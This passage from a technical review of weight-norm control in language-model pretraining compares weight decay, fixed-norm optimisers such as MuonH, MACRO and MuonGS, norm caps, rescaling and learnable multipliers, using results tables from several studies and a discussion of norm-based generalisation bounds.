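Yuan and colleagues tested the learning-rate conversion on a GPT-2-style network modified to be exactly scale-invariant. With each optimizer tuned separately, Muon's loss fell faster early on, but MuonH's was lower at the end. Because the crossover seen in ordinary networks also appears in this one, imperfect scale invariance cannot be its cause. With converted learning rates, each optimizer reproduced the other's whole loss curve.

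In the next experiments, on an ordinary network, the comparison between Muon and MuonH depended on how the schedule ended. When the learning rate fell to zero, tuned Muon reached a loss of 3.217 and tuned MuonH 3.213. When it fell only to a tenth of its peak, both reached 3.238. In the second case, MuonH's effective learning rate ended at 10% of its peak, as the schedule specified, but Muon's ended at 4.7% on average, because its weights had roughly doubled in norm since the effective rate peaked.

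After Yuan and colleagues lowered MuonH's final learning rate to 4.7% of the peak as well, its loss dropped to 3.221. A Muon run that followed MuonH's effective schedule also reached 3.221, against 3.238 for ordinary Muon. This match doesn't prove that the schedule explains the whole improvement, because the Muon run computed its gradients on a copy of the weights rescaled to norm R. The network therefore used fixed-norm weights at every training step, and only the stored copy could grow. The experiment on the exactly scale-invariant network avoids this problem because the norm cannot affect that network's loss. The runs of Liu and colleagues also avoid it, since they matched effective learning rates across very different norms. They conclude that Hyperball, like weight decay, affects the loss mainly through the schedule it produces.

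The mismatch can also go the other way. In Apte's much longer runs with constant decay, the norm fell late in training, and Muon's effective learning rate dropped only about fourfold while η dropped tenfold. Fixing the norm would have made the schedule steeper there, whereas it made the schedule shallower in Yuan and colleagues' runs. A comparison between Hyperball and weight decay on one schedule is therefore hard to interpret unless the effective learning rate is recorded.

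Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, ran into the same issue with a popular schedule that keeps η constant for most of training and lowers it over the last 20%. The schedule relies on the growing norm in ordinary training to lower the effective learning rate during the constant phase. Fixing the norm removes this effect, and a plain linear decline in η worked better.

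### Learning rates across widths, depths and run lengths

Developers usually tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, so it matters how much the best value changes with model size. Wen and colleagues trained models with 4 to 512 layers at a width of 128, and models with widths of 128 to 2,048 at 4 layers, on 10 billion tokens each. They tried learning rates in steps of √2. With the Hyperball optimizers, AdamH and MuonH, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 across depths and across widths, which is at most one step. With AdamW and MuonW, it varied by a factor of 2 to 4.

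The width result is consistent with the AdamW findings in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn et al., 2025). Under µP, a model that is m times as wide gets a learning rate m times smaller. If λ stays the same, ηλ also falls m-fold, and at equilibrium the weights rotate √m times more slowly. Independent weight decay instead multiplies λ by m, which keeps ηλ constant. Going from a width of 128 to 2,048, for example, would take λ from 0.1 to 1.6. In models with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, learning rates transferred well with the raised λ, less well without weight decay, and poorly with the unchanged λ.

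µP's rule rests on an assumption about how strongly a change in the weights affects a layer's output. It supposes that the rows of an update line up with the layer's inputs at any width, whereas the weights themselves line up only by chance, and less so in wider layers. The same relative change to the weights would then alter the outputs of a wider layer more. Kosson and colleagues measured this during training and found that it holds only briefly at the start. After that, equal relative updates produced roughly equal relative changes in the outputs at both widths they compared. Raising λ restores equal relative updates, and a fixed norm provides them from the first step.

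A fixed norm does not provide the slow start that a wide model gets from µP and the raised λ. With those settings, the model begins with smaller relative updates and reaches its equilibrium rate gradually, which works like an extra warmup. This helped with AdamW, and even a linear warmup over half of training did not replace it, though an exponential one largely did. Kosson and colleagues suggest that Muon may need less warmup because its updates line up only weakly with the inputs throughout training. In support of this, the 181-million-parameter runs of Hägele and colleagues with Muon and a fixed norm had lower loss without any warmup.

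How the learning rate should change with depth is more contentious. Ren and colleagues argue that Wen and colleagues overlooked how changes accumulate across layers. If each of L layers adds its output to the residual sum with a multiplier α, and every matrix turns by the learning rate η per step, the function can change by as much as Lαη. With α proportional to 1/√L, a common choice, η should also be proportional to 1/√L. In their models, the best learning rate fell from 0.016 at 8 layers to 0.008 at 24 layers without this correction, and stayed between 0.014 and 0.016 with it. The best loss at each depth was about the same either way, so the correction reduces the tuning needed but doesn't improve the model.

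The formula assumes the worst case, in which the changes from all layers add up in the same direction. It predicts an elevenfold drop in the best η between 4 and 512 layers, but Wen and colleagues measured a 1.4-fold drop. Their models arranged the normalisation layers differently, which may explain some of the gap. Hägele and colleagues multiplied each block's output by 1/L. The formula predicts no change in the best η in that case, and they found none.

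In the blog post, Wen, Dang and colleagues wrote that it lets hyperparameters transfer "without retuning", but this does not hold when the length of training changes. Ren and colleagues found that MuonH's best learning rate is proportional to T^(−0.32), where T is the number of training tokens, so a run 16 times as long needs a learning rate about 2.4 times lower. Other researchers had earlier found the same exponent for AdamW.

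If these rules are wrong, fixing the norm can take more computation than using weight decay. Ren and colleagues tuned each method once, on the smallest model, and scaled up to 3.8 billion parameters. To reach the same loss, Muon with weight decay needed 1.58 times as much computation as MuonH with the rules for depth and training length. MuonH without those rules needed about 1.4 times as much as Muon. The Muon baseline had rules for width and depth but none for training length, so the missing rule probably explains part of MuonH's 1.58-fold advantage.

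### What normalisation layers already do

A fixed norm limits how much a matrix can amplify its input, and so does a normalisation layer. To measure this overlap, An and colleagues removed the usual RMSNorm layers from a 330-million-parameter model, leaving only a few normalisations without trainable gains, and compared Muon with their own optimiser, MACRO. MACRO removes the part of the momentum that would change the norm, applies Muon's transformation to the rest, takes the step and rescales the weights to the fixed norm.

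| Learning rate | Muon | MACRO, fixed Frobenius norm | MACRO, fixed spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 2.912 | 2.901 | 2.820 |
| 0.01 | 2.813 | 2.758 | 2.739 |
| 0.03 | Diverged | 2.781 | 2.819 |

Without the normalisation layers, fixing the norm lowered the best loss by 0.055 to 0.074, about ten times the improvement in the standard architecture. So normalisation layers, which most language models have, already provide most of the benefit of a fixed norm.

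In the standard architecture, the size of the fixed norm hardly mattered. An and colleagues varied R from half the standard value to five times it in a 600-million-parameter model, with the same relative step length in every run, and the perplexity stayed between 15.30 and 15.33. This is strong evidence that a smaller norm does not help by itself once how fast the weights turn is controlled. Adding weight decay to the fixed norm changed the loss by at most 0.001, which fits the argument that rescaling cancels the decay. Fixing the Frobenius norm and fixing the spectral norm gave similar results.

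Fixing the norm made the largest difference in low-precision training. Developers usually keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights even when they compute in bfloat16. An and colleagues stored the master copy, gradients and optimiser state in bfloat16 too. This raised Muon's final loss by 1.15 in a 240-million-parameter model and by 0.94 in a 600-million-parameter one. It raised MACRO's by only 0.02 with the Frobenius norm fixed, and by 0.03 to 0.05 with the spectral norm fixed.

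The cause is rounding. Near 0.07, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so a change smaller than about 0.00024 is rounded away. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, weight decay would subtract only 0.000007 per step from such a weight, so the stored value never changes. Without decay, the weights grew, the updates became smaller relative to them, and many updates were then rounded away too. MACRO rescales the weights explicitly, so its norm stayed under control, and it lost updates only late in training, after η had fallen to around 0.002. Weight decay can therefore fail silently in low precision, but keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights avoids the problem.

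### Learning the magnitude separately

A normalisation layer cancels the overall scale of a matrix, but not the relative sizes of its rows and columns. Those decide which features a layer amplifies. Hägele and colleagues therefore fix the norm of the direction and add two sets of trainable multipliers:

W = diag(γ_row) · Ŵ · diag(γ_col)

Here Ŵ has a fixed Frobenius norm, γ_row holds one multiplier per row and γ_col one per column. At each step the optimiser divides the multipliers out of W to get Ŵ, updates Ŵ with Muon or Adam, rescales it to the fixed norm, updates the multipliers with Adam, and multiplies the factors back together. The forward pass uses only the combined matrix W. The multipliers only change how fast the model learns the row and column sizes. They don't let it compute anything new, because W could already have any rows and columns.

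Hägele and colleagues ran the ablations on a 181-million-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens, a long run for its size. Fixing the norm lowered the best loss with both Adam and Muon, and they report that it provided most of the gain. It made almost no difference whether they fixed the norm of each row, each column or the whole matrix. Adding multipliers lowered the loss further, and using one per row and one per column together worked best. A single multiplier for the whole matrix was not enough, as expected from scale invariance.

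Hyperball fixes the norm of the updates as well as that of the weights, and these runs help separate the two effects. Fixing the update norm matters little for Muon, because all singular values of its update are already close to one and rescaling the update mostly changes the units of η. Adam's updates get longer when the gradients are steadier, so some of AdamH's gain could come from fixing their norm. Hägele and colleagues did not change the base optimiser's update length, apart from a constant factor for Muon, and fixing the weight norm still helped Adam. Fixing the update norm is therefore not necessary for a gain, though it may add to one.

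They also applied the method to nGPT's architecture. The published nGPT beat their base model, and their optimiser on nGPT's architecture beat nGPT, by a wider margin with Muon. Some of nGPT's advantage therefore comes from its architecture, and its way of fixing norms can be improved.

The Muon version reached AdamW's loss with about half the computation on mixture-of-experts models with 270 to 810 million active parameters. It also beat Muon with weight decay throughout the tested range. The reduction in computation is the combined effect of the change from Adam to Muon, the fixed norm and the multipliers. For the baselines, Hägele and colleagues used λ = 0.1 on the smallest model and published rules for adjusting η and λ to larger ones, but they did not check whether those rules suit Muon.

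Fixing the norm can also make an optimiser change work when weight decay does not. After stronger decay failed to restore the benefit of their slow momentum, Zhu and colleagues replaced the decay with a fixed Frobenius norm and, after each step, rotated the stored momentum with the weights to keep it perpendicular to them. Their optimiser reached a lower final loss than Muon in dense and mixture-of-experts models from 0.12 to 2.3 billion parameters, and the advantage persisted in longer runs. The comparison with Muon changes both the momentum and the norm control, but the failed attempt with stronger decay (λ = 0.2) shows that matching the norm at the end of a run is not enough. Raising λ also changes how fast the weights rotate during training, whereas with a fixed norm the learning rate sets that speed.

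## Experiments with looser limits on norm growth

Fixing the norm at every step is the strictest form of norm control. Looser methods pull the norm gradually towards a target, cap it, reset it from time to time, or remove only the part of each update that increases it.

### A target other than zero

Weight decay pulls the weights towards a norm of zero. Loshchilov (2023), in *Weight Norm Control*, argued that zero need not be the best target and generalised the rule to any other. After the usual update, the method, AdamWN, applies

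W ← W − k(1 − rR₀/‖W‖)W

where R₀ is the starting norm, r is the target as a multiple of R₀, and k is the strength of the pull. Each step closes a fraction k of the gap. With k = 0.01 and a target of 2R₀, a norm of 2.5R₀ becomes 2.495R₀. Setting r to zero and k to ηλ gives AdamW, while k = 1 takes the norm to its target at once.

Loshchilov trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on about 49 billion tokens, with k = 0.01. AdamW with λ = 0.1 and AdamWN with r = 2 finished at the same weight norm, but AdamWN had the lower validation loss, 2.884 against 2.902. In another experiment, AdamW needed twice as many steps to reach 2.88. AdamWN was slower at first but later overtook AdamW.

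Both runs ended with the same norm and learning rate, and therefore the same effective learning rate, so the difference must come from earlier in training. Loshchilov suspects that AdamW wastes computation by first growing the weights and then shrinking them. A temporarily larger norm also lowers the effective learning rate in the middle of the run, which could explain the gap even if no computation is wasted.

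### An upper limit for each matrix

Franke, Hefenbrock and colleagues, in *Improving Deep Learning Optimization through Constrained Parameter Regularization*, cap the norm of each matrix instead of steering it to a set value. They posted a first version in November 2023, four days before Loshchilov's paper, and the two projects were independent. For each matrix, the optimiser keeps a number m, which starts at zero and changes at every step:

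m ← max(0, m + ‖W‖² − κ)

Here κ is the limit on the squared norm. The optimiser then shrinks the matrix in proportion to m. While the squared norm is above κ, m grows and the shrinkage gets stronger until the norm comes back down. Once it is below κ, m falls to zero and the shrinkage stops. This is in effect weight decay with a separate, self-adjusting strength for each matrix.

The limit, κ, comes from the training run. In the version that worked best for language models, each matrix trains freely until its squared norm stops accelerating, and κ is set to the squared norm at that point. For one feed-forward matrix this happened at step 7,400 of 200,000, after the learning-rate warmup had ended at step 5,000. Under the noise model, the squared norm grows fastest at the peak learning rate, so the limit may depend more on the learning-rate schedule than on the size that suits the matrix.

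| GPT-2 model | Best AdamW perplexity | Perplexity with the cap | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 18.23 | 17.97 | 0.014 |
| 354M | 16.04 | 15.58 | 0.029 |

The results are averages over three random seeds. At 124 million parameters, AdamW needed 300,000 steps to match the capped model's result at 200,000. The AdamW baseline for the larger model was weaker because it was tuned over three values of λ but only one learning rate. As in Loshchilov's runs, AdamW was ahead early and behind at the end. A matrix whose norm would otherwise keep growing stays at its cap, so in practice the method often resembles fixing the norm a few thousand steps into training.

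*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) changes nGPT's rule that weight vectors have length exactly 1 to a rule that they have length at most 1, because a cap allows some weights that a fixed norm rules out, such as a row of zeros. The resulting model, anGPT, still normalises the queries, the keys and the output of each attention and feed-forward block. After each residual update, however, it multiplies the result by a factor that doesn't depend on the input, whereas nGPT divides by the vector's measured length. It also adds constant factors after the weight matrices. These factors work because the length of a vector with many random entries varies little, so a constant can replace the measured length. The model needs neither weight decay nor warmup.

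At 500 million parameters and budgets of 5 to 70 billion tokens, anGPT reached the loss of a GPT with QK-norm about 1.4 times as fast on average, and nGPT about 1.29 times as fast. Most of that speedup comes from the architecture. In an ablation on 10 billion tokens, a version of nGPT improved on a GPT without QK-norm by 3.0% with fixed lengths and by 3.4% with capped lengths. Each setting had only one run, so the 0.4-point gap could be chance.

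### Resetting the size from time to time

In *Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training*, Owen, Kumar and colleagues (2025) kept AdamW and its weight decay of 0.1, and added target variance rescaling every billion tokens. This method subtracts the mean of a weight matrix's entries, scales the entries to a chosen standard deviation and adds the mean back. The mean is usually close to zero, so this roughly amounts to resetting the RMS of the entries.

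They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 billion tokens and averaged its accuracy over seven question-answering and reasoning tasks. With the standard initialisation, random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, the model scored 49.8%. The runs in the table also start deeper layers with smaller weights, which helped on its own.

| Starting standard deviation | No rescaling | Rescaled to the starting value |
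|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| 0.01 | 51.1% | 52.3% |
| 0.008 | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| 0.006 | 50.3% | 52.2% |

Rescaling had no effect at 0.02 and added 0.5 to 1.9 points at smaller sizes. The best run, which started at 0.006 with a target of 0.01, scored 52.5%. Of its 2.7-point gain over the standard start, 2.2 points came from rescaling and 0.5 from the changed starting weights. The largest gain on a single task was 4.6 points, on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag. The gains don't follow a smooth pattern, and part of each could be noise because each setting was run only once.

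With a target of 0.006, the training loss went up and down in cycles. Owen and colleagues attribute this to updates that are too large for such small weights. The billion tokens between resets took about 120 steps. Under the noise model, that many steps at the peak learning rate of 0.0006 would raise the RMS from 0.006 to roughly 0.009, so each reset would raise the effective learning rate by about half. With a target of 0.02, the weights would grow by only about 5% between resets, and the loss was stable at that target. Cycles also appeared when Owen and colleagues lowered the target for deeper layers, which fits the same explanation.

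Smaller weights also reduced extreme activations, the few values inside a network that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. These hamper quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits, because when the available levels have to cover one huge value, the ordinary values share only a few of them. The best rescaled model had far lower peak activations than the baseline in every layer, and the peaks rose with both the starting and the target size of the weights. The measurement used one short text ("Summer is warm. Winter is cold.") and is indirect evidence about how well a quantised model would work.

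### Controlling the size of each row

Under Muon without weight decay, the spectral norm drifts upward. Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026), in *Muown*, asked which property of the matrix is responsible, and split the squared spectral norm into two factors:

‖W‖² (spectral) = (length of the longest row)² × alignment

The alignment factor measures how closely the rows point in the same direction, with shorter rows counting less. It is 1 if the rows are all at right angles to each other. The matrix from the first section with 2.5 in every entry has rows of length √12.5 ≈ 3.54 that point in the same direction. Its alignment is 2, so its squared spectral norm is 12.5 × 2 = 25. The diagonal matrix with 3 and −4 has a longest row of length 4 and an alignment of 1, so its squared spectral norm is 4² × 1 = 16.

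In a 500-million-parameter model trained with Muon, the spectral norm and the length of the longest row grew together, while the alignment rose briefly and then levelled off. When Lion and colleagues froze the row lengths at their starting values, the steady growth of the spectral norm disappeared. This is better evidence that row growth drives spectral-norm growth than the correlation between the two, because the intervention changes the suspected cause directly.

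Their optimiser, Muown, leaves the row lengths free but trains them separately from the directions. Adam updates one length per row, Muon updates the directions, and the optimiser multiplies the two back together, so the network itself doesn't change. Muown uses no weight decay by default. The stored directions can still grow, as in weight normalisation. Muown divides that growth out of the weights the network uses, but as the stored rows get longer, each step turns them by a smaller angle. Muown therefore controls the size of the weights but doesn't stop the effective learning rate from falling.

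| Model | Best Muon perplexity | Best Muown perplexity | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500M | 14.37 | 14.13 | 0.017 |
| 1B | 12.20 | 11.90 | 0.025 |
| 2.7B | 9.82 | 9.57 | 0.026 |

These gaps are several times as large as those between MuonH and well-tuned Muon in the previous section. The results at the two larger sizes come from single runs, and the baseline there had less tuning. Lion and colleagues chose Muon's λ of 0.1 from five values on a 124-million-parameter model, but at 1 and 2.7 billion parameters Muon did better with no decay. They did not try values in between, so some of the gap may be due to the choice of λ.

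Muown's gain in robustness is clearer. At a learning rate of 0.004, the 500-million-parameter Muon runs diverged without decay and varied widely between seeds with it, while Muown had its best result at that rate. Changing λ made no significant difference to Muown. Its extra computation added no measurable time once Lion and colleagues spread it over several processors. The method doesn't work for matrices that start with rows of zeros, because a zero row has no direction. The tests cover only dense models trained on up to 53 billion tokens.

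### Letting the model learn its scale

Velikanov and colleagues regard the equilibrium norm as a harmful by-product of training. The learning rate and λ set it, whereas the best scale for a matrix should depend on the data. They keep weight decay on the matrix and let trainable multipliers correct the result:

effective weight in row i, column j = rᵢ × Wᵢⱼ × cⱼ

Hägele and colleagues use the same kind of row and column multipliers, but on a matrix with a fixed norm. Here W settles at its equilibrium norm as usual. The multipliers are not bound by this equilibrium because their gradients are less noisy. After training, developers can merge them into the matrix, so they add no overhead when the model is in use.

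The experiments tested whether the equilibrium does any harm by varying η and λ for selected matrices while holding ηλ constant, which affects the norm but not how fast the weights change direction. When the output matrix had no multiplier, the loss rose at very large and very small norms. One trainable multiplier for the whole matrix was enough to keep the loss steady. In the feed-forward blocks, the loss rose at large norms with both Adam and Muon when the gains of the normalisation layers were frozen. Multipliers for the blocks again compensated for this.

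This seems to conflict with the experiments of Liu and colleagues, in which widely different norms gave almost the same loss. The results probably differ because Velikanov and colleagues removed the trainable gains that normally compensate for a badly scaled matrix, and because the output matrix isn't scale-invariant. Both sets of results suggest that the size of a matrix matters little as long as something else in the model can correct for it.

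Row and column multipliers also helped in a model with the ordinary gains. Velikanov and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter hybrid model, which combines attention with another kind of sequence layer, on 200 billion tokens, about 20 times the Chinchilla budget. The multipliers raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 30.8% to 32.0% with Adam and from 31.9% to 33.0% with Muon. They improved accuracy with Adam about as much as switching from Adam to Muon did. Most of the gain with Muon came from reasoning and mathematics tests, and scores on the knowledge tests barely changed. Row lengths in the trained model also varied much more with the multipliers, so the extra freedom changed what the model learned.

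The multipliers needed some norm control of their own. Attention scores depend only on the product of the query and key multipliers, so one can grow while the other shrinks without changing the output. This drift is harmless in exact arithmetic, but in bfloat16 it led to large activations and sometimes to failed runs. A weight decay of 0.002 on the multipliers stopped the drift. The multipliers also had large gradients early in training, which triggered gradient clipping and shrank the updates to all the other weights. Velikanov and colleagues therefore excluded the multipliers' gradients from the norm used to decide when to clip.

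### Removing only the outward part

Glentis and colleagues removed something narrower. Their optimiser, MuonGS, subtracts from each Muon update O its component along the current weights:

Õ = O − (⟨W, O⟩/‖W‖²) W, then W ← W − ηÕ

GS stands for Gram–Schmidt, the standard procedure for making vectors perpendicular. For example, if a matrix has entries 3 and 4, its update has entries 1 and −2, and η = 0.1, then the inner product is 3 − 8 = −5. It is negative, so subtracting the update from the weights would increase their norm. Dividing the inner product by the squared norm of 25 gives −0.2, and subtracting −0.2 times the weights from the update leaves 1.6 and −1.2, which is perpendicular to the weights. The norm then grows from 5 to 5.004, compared with 5.104 under the original update.

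With no component along the weights, a step adds only its own squared length to the squared norm:

‖W after the step‖² = ‖W‖² + η²‖Õ‖²

A Muon update has a squared Frobenius norm of at most p, the smaller dimension of the matrix, and projecting out a component can only shorten it. After t steps at a constant learning rate η, the squared norm of the weights is therefore at most ‖W₀‖² + pη²t, so the norm grows at most like √t. This bound holds for any loss and any sequence of gradients, with or without momentum, because the projection acts on the finished update.

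For a 768-by-768 matrix that starts at norm 20, with η = 0.005 and 100,000 steps, the limit on the norm is about 48. Under ordinary Muon, the norm could reach about 13,900 if every update pointed straight outward. If the gradients were pure noise, it could reach about 270, because momentum of 0.95 multiplies the growth of the squared norm by up to 39. The projection removes this factor, so it slows growth even when the gradients have no steady outward component.

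AdamP already removed the radial part for Adam in 2020, but only for weights that pass a test for scale invariance, whereas MuonGS removes it for every matrix that Muon updates. *Decoupled Orthogonal Dynamics* (2026) describes AdamO, an optimiser that also treats the radial and tangential parts separately, and reports better results than AdamW and AdamP on vision and language tasks.

Glentis and colleagues compared MuonGS mainly with MuonH, on models of 160 and 400 million parameters. They trained the smaller model on about 3 to 25 billion tokens and the larger on 8 to 63 billion, or one to eight times the Chinchilla budget for each size. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser, model size and training length. MuonGS had lower perplexity in the longer runs. They fitted a curve to MuonH's losses and estimated that MuonH would need about 7–15% more tokens to catch up. This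 estimate is rough because the curve has three constants and was fitted to only a handful of budgets.

MuonGS also had the lower perplexity in a mixture-of-experts model with one billion total parameters, 135 million of them active, after both 10.8 and 21.6 billion tokens. A shorter comparison of four methods at 20,000 steps included a search over λ for MuonW. MuonGS did best, followed by MuonH, MuonW and Muon without decay.

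### Why a growing norm can beat a fixed one

MuonGS outperformed MuonH even though its weight norm rose gradually over 20,000 steps while MuonH's stayed constant. A smaller or steadier norm is therefore not always better. Glentis and colleagues use the accumulated effective learning rate to explain why norm control helps, but it can't account for this result. For MuonGS they guarantee only that this quantity grows like √T over T steps, whereas a fixed norm guarantees growth in proportion to T. They leave open which rate of norm growth works best.

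The learning rate schedule is a more likely explanation. On a scale-invariant matrix, MuonGS and MuonH change the direction of the weights in almost the same way, except for the size of each turn. Both used a nominal schedule of the same shape, but the growing norm under MuonGS lowered the effective rate further, starting while the nominal rate was still constant. Liu and colleagues had also found that a larger norm late in training gave a lower loss. If this is right, MuonH should match MuonGS when it follows the effective learning rate recorded from a MuonGS run, which would be simple to test.

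When Graldi and colleagues removed the radial part in their 124-million-parameter model but kept the weight decay, the norm stopped growing, but the final validation loss was higher than AdamW's at the same peak learning rate. Under the noise model, most of the growth comes from the overlap between successive steps, which the projection removes. At a momentum of 0.9, unchanged decay would then reduce the equilibrium norm by a factor of about 4.4 and raise the effective learning rate by the same factor. The run may have needed only a lower learning rate or less decay. MuonGS avoids the problem by not applying decay to these matrices.

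In *RODE*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) make one of the few comparisons of several kinds of norm control in the same model. Their method stores the norm of each matrix as a separate number, trains that number on the radial part of the gradient, and keeps the direction update perpendicular to the weights. They trained a GPT-2 model for 8,000 steps with three seeds.

| Method | Validation loss |
|---|---|
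| Muon | 3.027 |
| Muon with fixed norms | 3.008 |
| RODE's direction update with fixed norms | 2.977 |
| RODE's direction update with trained norms | 2.977 |

Training the norm did no better than fixing it, as expected for scale-invariant matrices, whose radial gradient is zero and so leaves the norm at its initial value. The better direction update helped more than fixing the norm did, but Xu and colleagues tuned RODE's learning rates, while Muon with fixed norms used plain Muon's settings.

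A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 3.346 with RODE and 4.145 with Muon, and RODE with fixed norms did better still. The learning rates for these runs all came from a search on a 114-million-parameter model. The gap of 0.8 is far larger than any other in this field, and it more likely reflects a learning rate that didn't suit Muon at the larger size than a real advantage for RODE.

A fixed norm did worse than a growing one in the MuonGS experiments, but matched or beat a trained one in the RODE experiments. The other comparisons provide little evidence on whether to fix the norm or let it change, because Lion and colleagues did not test Muown against MuonH, and Velikanov and colleagues compared their multipliers with ordinary training. The MuonGS results are the most direct evidence, but they only cover dense models up to 400 million parameters and mixtures of experts up to 135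 million active parameters.

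## Whether lower norms improve generalisation

The claim that smaller weights generalise better can mean that a model with smaller weights has a smaller generalisation gap (its loss on new text minus its loss on its training text), a lower validation loss, or better results on other tasks, such as answering exam questions after further training. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a model that gives each of 128,256 tokens the same probability has no gap, but its loss is 11.76 on any text. In the one-billion-parameter models that Han and colleagues trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the gap shrank steadily as the weight decay λ rose, but the validation loss was lowest at λ = 0.6 and rose beyond that.

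### Why the gap is tiny when text is fresh

When no text repeats, the optimiser computes the loss on each batch before using that batch to update the weights, so the training loss already measures performance on unseen text. Filatov, Wang and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* and judge their models by training loss alone. It also explains why D'Angelo and colleagues found only a small gap between training and validation loss at every λ. With fresh text, norm control can hardly shrink this gap, so it can only help the model learn faster or reach a better solution.

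Han and colleagues measured a different gap, between the validation loss and the finished model's loss when run again on its training text. This gap is not zero, because a model memorises a little of its training text even after one pass. Weight decay probably shrinks the gap by making the model forget. At a learning rate of η = 0.001, an update loses 63% of its size over 10,000 steps with a weight decay of λ = 0.1, and over 1,000 steps with λ = 1.

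### What norm-based bounds promise

Learning theory gives a reason to expect a smaller gap from smaller weights. In 2017 Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky proved a well-known bound of this kind for classifiers made of weight matrices and simple activation functions. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a small term for bad luck in the sample, it is

error on new examples ≤ error at margin γ + (B / (γ√n)) · P · S

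The margin is the amount by which the score of the right answer beats the best wrong one, and the "error at margin γ" is the share of training examples whose margin is below γ. B is the typical length of an input, and n is the number of independent training examples. P is the product of the spectral norms of all the weight matrices, which limits how much the network can amplify a change in its input. S is a correction that depends on how far the rows of each matrix are from a reference matrix chosen in advance:

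S = [ Σ (rᵢ / ‖Wᵢ‖)^(2/3) ]^(3/2)

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the spectral norm of matrix i and rᵢ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of Wᵢ minus its reference matrix.

The bound is low when a network gets most training examples right by a wide margin without amplifying its input much. Small weights alone do not lower it. In a network with 24 matrices, ReLU activations and no normalisation, halving every matrix divides P by 2²⁴, about 17 million, but it divides every margin by the same number, so the bound stays the same.

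The bound is also far too loose to predict anything about a language model. Suppose those 24 matrices are 1,000 by 1,000, with independent random entries and a spectral norm of 2. P is then about 17 million, and S is about 59,000 if the reference matrices are zero. Even if B/γ is 1, the second term stays above 1 until n reaches about 10²⁴. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative with fewer examples. By comparison, Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling on 45 trillion (4.5 × 10¹³) tokens.

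The theorem is even harder to apply to transformers, because an ordinary transformer has no finite limit on how much it can amplify changes in its input. The theorem also assumes that examples are independent, but neighbouring tokens are not, and it counts wrong answers, while the pretraining loss is computed from log-probabilities.

### Why the raw norm is a poor measure

Normalisation layers cause a separate problem that a tighter bound would not fix. Doubling a scale-invariant matrix doubles its Frobenius, spectral and ℓ∞ norms but leaves the function, and therefore the generalisation gap, unchanged. A rule that predicts a larger gap from a larger raw norm is therefore wrong for such a matrix. Consistent with this, perplexity hardly changed when An and colleagues varied the fixed norm tenfold.

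A sensible measure must not depend on the scale of the weights. The stable rank meets this requirement because it is a ratio of two norms. The raw norm is directly meaningful only where nothing cancels the scale, as in the output embedding.

### Fresh text and repeated text

The most direct test of weight decay as a regulariser compares training on fresh and repeated text. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models with and without decay, on either 96 billion fresh tokens or 1 billion tokens repeated 96 times. They tested both ordinary models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides.

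| Model | 96 billion fresh tokens | 1 billion tokens, 96 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No benefit from decay, and faster convergence without it | Much worse validation loss and benchmark scores without decay |
| Diffusion | No benefit from decay, and faster convergence without it | Little harm without decay, but better final results with it |

Both settings process the same number of tokens. If decay helped only by raising the effective learning rate, it should have helped about equally in both. The large benefit for ordinary models on repeated text therefore looks like classical regularisation, where decay stops the model from memorising. Removing decay increased the weight norm in all four comparisons, but on fresh text the larger norm did no visible harm to validation loss.

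D'Angelo and colleagues and Glentis and colleagues found that runs with decay ended at a lower loss, which seems to contradict the fresh-text result. But such a small gain is easy to miss when comparing two runs, and D'Angelo and colleagues saw it only late in training. Ni and colleagues still recommend decay, because large weights are risky in bfloat16. Between 128 and 256, this format can store only whole numbers, so tokens with slightly different scores can tie.

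In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 257-million-parameter models on 100 million repeated tokens. The diffusion models' robustness probably comes from the hidden tokens. These models get a different version of the same text on every pass, which makes the text harder to memorise. But their advantage over ordinary models shrinks once weight decay is strong enough.

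| Model | Validation loss, λ = 0.1 | Validation loss, strong decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

A diffusion model's loss is an upper bound on its true loss, so the ordinary model's lower loss (3.42 against 3.48) does not show that it is better. The ordinary model's improvement of 0.46 overstates the effect of decay, because Xu and colleagues also retuned its learning rate and number of passes. The diffusion model's improvement of 0.12 is the cleaner measurement of that effect, because its other settings stayed the same.

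Adding another regulariser to strong weight decay can reduce validation loss further. When Xu and colleagues added a second loss, computed on inputs with some tokens hidden, the validation loss of a strongly decayed 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that, at 200 to 400 million tokens, this is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

### How strong the decay has to be

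In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) searched for the best weight decay when training repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. With the usual λ of 0.1, models overfitted when trained for too many passes, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When λ, learning rate and number of passes were tuned jointly, the loss fell steadily as model size increased. The last two columns are calculated with the noise model for AdamW, using the peak learning rate and momentum of 0.9.

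| Parameters | Best λ | Best η | Passes | Equilibrium RMS | Turn per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 0.8 | 0.003 | 16 | 0.043 | 0.9° |
| 300M | 1.6 | 0.003 | 16 | 0.031 | 1.3° |
| 600M | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 | 0.013 | 1.1° |
| 1.4B | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 | 0.013 | 1.1° |

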